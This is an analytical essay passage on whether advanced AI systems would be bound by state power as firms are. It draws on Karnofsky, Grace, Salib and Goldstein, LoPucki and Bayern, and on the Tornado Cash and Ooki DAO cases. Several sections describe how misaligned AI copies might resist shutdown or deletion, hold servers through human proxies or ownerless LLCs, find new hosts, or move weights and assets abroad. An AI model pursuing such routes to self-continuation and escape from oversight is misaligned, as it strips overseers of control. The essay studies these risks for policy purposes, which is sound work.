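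The numbers follow from how much more computing it takes to train a model than to run it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such model takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Both assumptions are rough, and at 50 copies per server, 300 million copies would need nearly three times the world's current AI computing capacity.

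People could respond by switching off the servers, which Karnofsky agrees would be an obstacle, especially if most copies ran in a few large data centres. The copies would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a site with servers under their own control. He expects they could find people to hold the site for them, so it would "officially be human property" and the authorities might be slow to see the danger.

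A base of this kind would be subject to the law. If a person owns it, a court can order a search, and the police can seize the machines and arrest the owner. Karnofsky worries that officials would not know they needed to act, or would hesitate once the base had become powerful.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that arguments like this one would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from society's, do things no individual could do, and gather power and resources. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken control of the future, yet Grace thinks the problems they cause have stayed manageable. A defender can answer that corporations are made up of people, who restrain them from inside, but would then have to explain why nothing similar would restrain AI.

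Grace also doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from access to a society's knowledge, trade and institutions. If AI systems cannot own property or receive wages, their earnings go to their owners, and the systems are at a severe disadvantage compared with people.

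*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she chose the wrong comparison. The US and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, so they are a better guide to what a very powerful AI system might do. The objection has some force, because states are a large part of what has restrained companies. Grace's comparison is reassuring only if states would restrain AI systems in a similar way.

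### Three legal situations

The answer depends on who, if anyone, stands between the AI system and the law.

Ordinarily, a company runs the AI system, so the system is tied to states in the same ways as the company. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that under present law an AI system is its owner's property and has neither rights nor duties, however capable it is. The owner may copy, change or delete it, and the courts and police will back the owner against anyone who interferes.

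In another situation, software makes the decisions but a person or a registered company signs the contracts, owns the equipment and pays the bills. Karnofsky's headquarters would be an example.

The remaining possibility is a system that no lawful owner directs. It might be a copy running on somebody's machines without permission, or a program its makers released and can no longer change. The machines still have an owner, who has not agreed to what the program is doing and may not know about it.

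### Dependence on other people's rights

On one view, an AI system without legal standing would depend on states more than a multinational does. A multinational can buy a building or sue a supplier that keeps its deposit. An AI system can do neither in its own name, so it needs other people or companies to own the servers, hold the bank account and enforce the contracts, and each of them is under some state's jurisdiction.

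Lacking legal standing also makes an AI system easy to cheat. Suppose a system earns $1 million and a man holds the money for it in his account. If he keeps it, the system cannot take him to court. It could stop sending him business, but that threat does little to deter him if $1 million is more than he expects to earn by staying honest. Companies solve this problem with enforceable contracts, but Salib and Goldstein describe agreements between people and AI systems under current law as unenforceable at best.

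Cryptocurrency removes part of this dependence. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) points out that software can now do business on its own account, without a bank and without belonging financially to anyone. But a power company or chip supplier still has to accept the payment, deliver the goods and obey local law. Cryptocurrency therefore helps a program keep its earnings more than it helps the program get a building with a grid connection.

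### Penalties with nothing to act on

The opposite view is that AI systems without legal standing would be less tied to states, because governments would have fewer ways to discipline them. Governments discipline firms by fining them, withdrawing licences, seizing factories and arresting managers. Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition app after officials threatened their local employees. An AI system that no lawful owner directs has no licence, no employees and no property in its name, so most of these measures would not work against it.

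Salib and Goldstein add that threats may fail even if a government can carry them out. They consider "misaligned" AI systems, which pursue goals their owners do not want. The owner of such a system has every reason to shut it down or retrain it. A fine or a criminal sentence therefore adds no deterrent, because the system already faces the worst outcome for its goals.

An AI system without legal standing may not be tied to a state at all. Suppose a firm keeps 80 if it complies with a government's demand and 60 if it leaves. It would lose 20 by leaving, and that loss measures how strongly it is tied to the state. A misaligned AI system that complies keeps 0, because its owner deletes it. If leaving gives it a small chance of carrying on, worth 5, it gains by leaving and its tie to the state is −5. The system may therefore have no reason to comply, even if it depends completely on chips in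 that country.

Governments can also stop the system by force. They seldom close a carmaker, because its workers would lose their jobs and its customers would have to look elsewhere. Fewer people would object if the police switched off servers running a program without permission. A state that is poor at deterring such a system may therefore still be good at stopping it, if it can find the hardware.

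### Tornado Cash

Courts have already dealt with software that nobody could control. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. It pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals with deposits. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove its main programs.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. Six users sued. A federal judge in Texas sided with the Treasury in 2023, but on 26 November 2024 an appeals court in New Orleans reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

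The sanctions law allowed the government to block property that a foreign person or organisation has an interest in. The appeals court reasoned that people can own a thing only if they can keep others from using it. Nobody could do that with the unchangeable programs, so the court concluded that they were not property and the Treasury could not block them. The judges noted that anyone with an internet connection could still use the programs despite the sanctions, and they left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

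The ruling is fairly direct evidence that a penalty designed for owners can fail to reach software that has no owner. But it interpreted one law from 1977, and Congress could write another that does not mention property. The sanctions also had a considerable effect while they lasted. The code-hosting site GitHub took down the project's pages, the company Circle froze digital dollars held at the listed addresses, and use of Tornado Cash fell sharply.

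States also convicted two developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, but its programs kept running. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges.

An advanced AI model would be much harder to keep running in this way. The Tornado Cash programs are small, and computers all over the world run them because users pay a fee for each transaction. A large model needs expensive servers, and whoever operates them can switch it off. But a capable AI system might look for a new host or persuade someone to help it, which Tornado Cash could not do because it only ever did what its code specified in 2020.

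### Ooki DAO

The case of Ooki DAO went the other way. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions by a vote of the people who hold its digital tokens, and software carries out many of those decisions. Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX handed control of the platform to the token holders in August 2021, partly in the hope of putting the platform beyond regulators' reach.

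The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. The group had no charter, office or directors, so it was unclear who should receive the court papers. A federal judge in California let the CFTC deliver them through the help box on the group's website and a post in its online forum. In December he ruled that the group could be sued as an "unincorporated association", an old legal category for people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company.

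Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, and in June 2023 the CFTC won by default. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the group from trading and ordered it to close its website. The order also covered the companies that provided its web hosting and domain name. It was easier to enforce against these companies, because they had offices and assets and no reason to defy a court for one customer.

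American courts could treat Ooki DAO as an organisation, even though it had not registered as one, because people still controlled it through their votes. They could not treat the main Tornado Cash programs as anybody's property, because nobody could change them. An AI system's legal position would depend mainly on whether any people still direct it. If none do, a court probably could not call it an association, because an association needs members.

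### A company with no human members

An AI system might get many of the benefits of legal standing by controlling a company. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners can write most of its internal rules. A founder registers an LLC and adopts rules under which it does whatever a certain program decides. The program need not be intelligent. The founder then transfers the program and its equipment to the company and withdraws, leaving it with no owners. The company can own property, make contracts and sue, and no person has a say in its internal decisions.

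Matt Scherer, a lawyer, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left, even if a literal reading of the law allows it. Bayern answers that companies with a single owner also once looked like a loophole but are now routine. He also argues that one willing state would be enough, because other states generally apply the law of the place where a company is registered to its internal affairs. Courts have not settled the question.

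Even if Bayern is right, the state would still have power over the company. He accepts that regulators could restrict its business, that a state could seek to dissolve it, and that it would lose lawsuits by default, as Ooki DAO did, unless the program could hire a lawyer.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) agrees that the law allows such companies and considers them a grave danger, particularly because software has no fear of punishment. Bayern had suggested that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the result. LoPucki replies that governments compete to sell charters, so a state that banned these companies would lose fees and their founders would register elsewhere. A company could also move after it was founded. Of the eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki examined, all but China and Japan let companies transfer their registration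 in or out by at least one method.

But LoPucki acknowledges that a government can seize whatever assets and operations remain in its territory, so the company stays subject to that government's rules in practice. DiDi's Cayman charter gave it no protection in China for the same reason. An AI system could change its charter much more easily than it could move its servers.

LoPucki thought a law requiring American companies to disclose their real owners was unlikely to pass, and cited a forecast that put an earlier bill's chances at 1%. But Congress passed such a law in January 2021. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect.

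### State laws against AI personhood

At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws group AI with animals, rivers and other things for which campaigners have sought personhood. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. Lawmakers in Oklahoma and Missouri have also proposed bans.

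A law that only denies personhood to AI does not clearly affect Bayern's company, because the legal person there is the LLC, not the software. Utah, for example, has let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as a special kind of company since 2024, although these still have human members. Ohio's proposed limits on directors and managers would come closer to preventing what Bayern describes, but only for companies governed by Ohio law.

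So far, states seem at least as keen to refuse AI systems legal standing as to sell it to them. This is weak evidence against LoPucki's view that competition makes restrictions impossible, because these bans have cost the states nothing. A better test would be whether a state would restrict companies run by software while they were paying it large fees.

### Which of a firm's ties carry over

| What ties a firm | AI run by a company | AI acting through a person or shell | AI with no lawful owner |
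|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Same as for the company | Some income needed, from any market | Little or none |
| Staff | Same as for the company | The people who act for it | Only people who maintain the machines |
| Courts | The company can sue | The shell can sue | No access |
| Property | The company's assets | The shell's assets | Nothing of its own |
| Hardware | Strong | Strong | Strong |

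**Customers.** Apple and ByteDance made large concessions to keep large markets because they wanted the profit. An AI system that only had to cover its own costs would need far less revenue. On the earlier estimates for hardware and electricity, running a million copies at 50 to a server would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or $1,300 per copy. A copy that could do skilled work might earn that in any of dozens of countries. The system would therefore have less reason than a company to stay in a large market, unless it aimed to grow as fast as a company does.

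A government can arrest the people who help an AI system, though not the system itself. Large computing sites need many such people to deal with hardware faults. A system that secretly used someone else's machines would depend on the owner's technicians, who would have no reason to protect it once they found out.

The tie to a home country may be the weakest. China could stop the sale of Manus largely because the founders were within its reach. An AI system has no family, passport or career in the country where its developer trained it. If its weights are already elsewhere, that country has no more power over it than any other. But while a company runs the system, the home government can act through the company's managers.

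**Courts and property.** An AI system without legal standing owns nothing that a court could protect or take. It still needs some state's law, as a firm does under the legal-order claim, because someone must have secure title to the servers it runs on. But it can benefit from that law only through the servers' owner.

**Hardware.** A multinational can survive the loss of a factory, but a copy of an AI model does nothing unless it is running on a machine. Hardware therefore ties AI down more than it does firms, though not necessarily to any one state. It also ties down running copies more than the model itself. As LoPucki observes, an algorithm can exist in several jurisdictions at once, so a government that seizes the servers stops the work there without destroying the model.

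### Duties without rights

Some lawyers would tie AI systems to states in a way that firms are not tied, by building obedience to the law into the software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for.

The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one, so the proposed rule that AI should follow the law would currently give it no duties to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that this category would not be entirely new, since Spanish law already recognises some entities that act in law without being full legal persons.

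A simpler solution would be to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains why this may not be enough. An AI agent might deal with hundreds of people at once or hand tasks to copies of itself, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing so. The test also can't be used for new rules that apply only to AI. And under ordinary employment law, an employer is liable for a worker's wrong only if the worker breached a legal duty, so a victim who wanted to hold an agent's user liable on this basis would first have to show that the agent had a duty.

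An agent designed this way would comply with a state's law even if the state couldn't punish it. But the design works only if the developer adopts it and nobody removes it later, which would be hard to ensure with open weights. An agent working in two countries could also face conflicting demands, as Fruehauf's French affiliate did when the United States banned a sale that the French government wanted. The developer would have to decide in advance which government the agent should obey, and would probably choose the one that could do the developer the most harm.

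### Rights as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think duties alone will not work, and they would start with rights. They model people and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI systems. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
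|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, people 1,000 | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | AIs 3,000, people 3,000 |

The AI systems do better by attacking, whatever people do. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people leave them alone, and 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack. The same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 under peace.

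A right not to be deleted might seem to help, because it would move some of the payoff in the lower left cell from people to AI systems, giving AIs 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI systems would then rather obey (1,500) than attack (1,000), and people would rather keep using them (3,500) than leave them alone (3,000).

But this result is fragile. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI systems from attacking, which would leave them with less than 2,999. People would do better by leaving the AI systems alone, so no such right would produce a stable peace. People might also withdraw the right later, and the AI systems would know this.

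Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Contracts create value, rather than only transferring it as a right not to be deleted would. For example, people might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. If such trade earns each side 300 a year for as long as peace lasts, then after seven years peace has given each side 5,100, more than a surprise attack would have brought. In this simplified example, each side still has to believe that the other will keep the peace, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

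If the argument is right, giving AI systems legal standing would tie them more closely to states. They would have savings and contracts to lose, and fines could work because there would be money to collect. Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as a condition for imposing further duties. Courts would also have to decide who holds the rights. If one of a thousand identical copies broke a contract, the other party would need to know whether it could collect from the rest.

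However, the same rights would remove the handicap that Grace describes. AI systems that could own servers and keep their earnings would need fewer favours from people and could accumulate resources much faster. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could still arise. Their model applies only if people and AI systems have something to offer each other, and it does not cover systems powerful enough to defeat people with little risk.

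The model treats all people as one player, although there are nearly 200 states. One government could offer AI systems property rights while its neighbours refused. That government would then have considerable influence over the AI systems through their property, while other governments would have very little. It could also seize the property, as Russia did with Danone's dairies. AI systems that expected this would have a reason to spread their servers and savings across several countries, as multinationals do.
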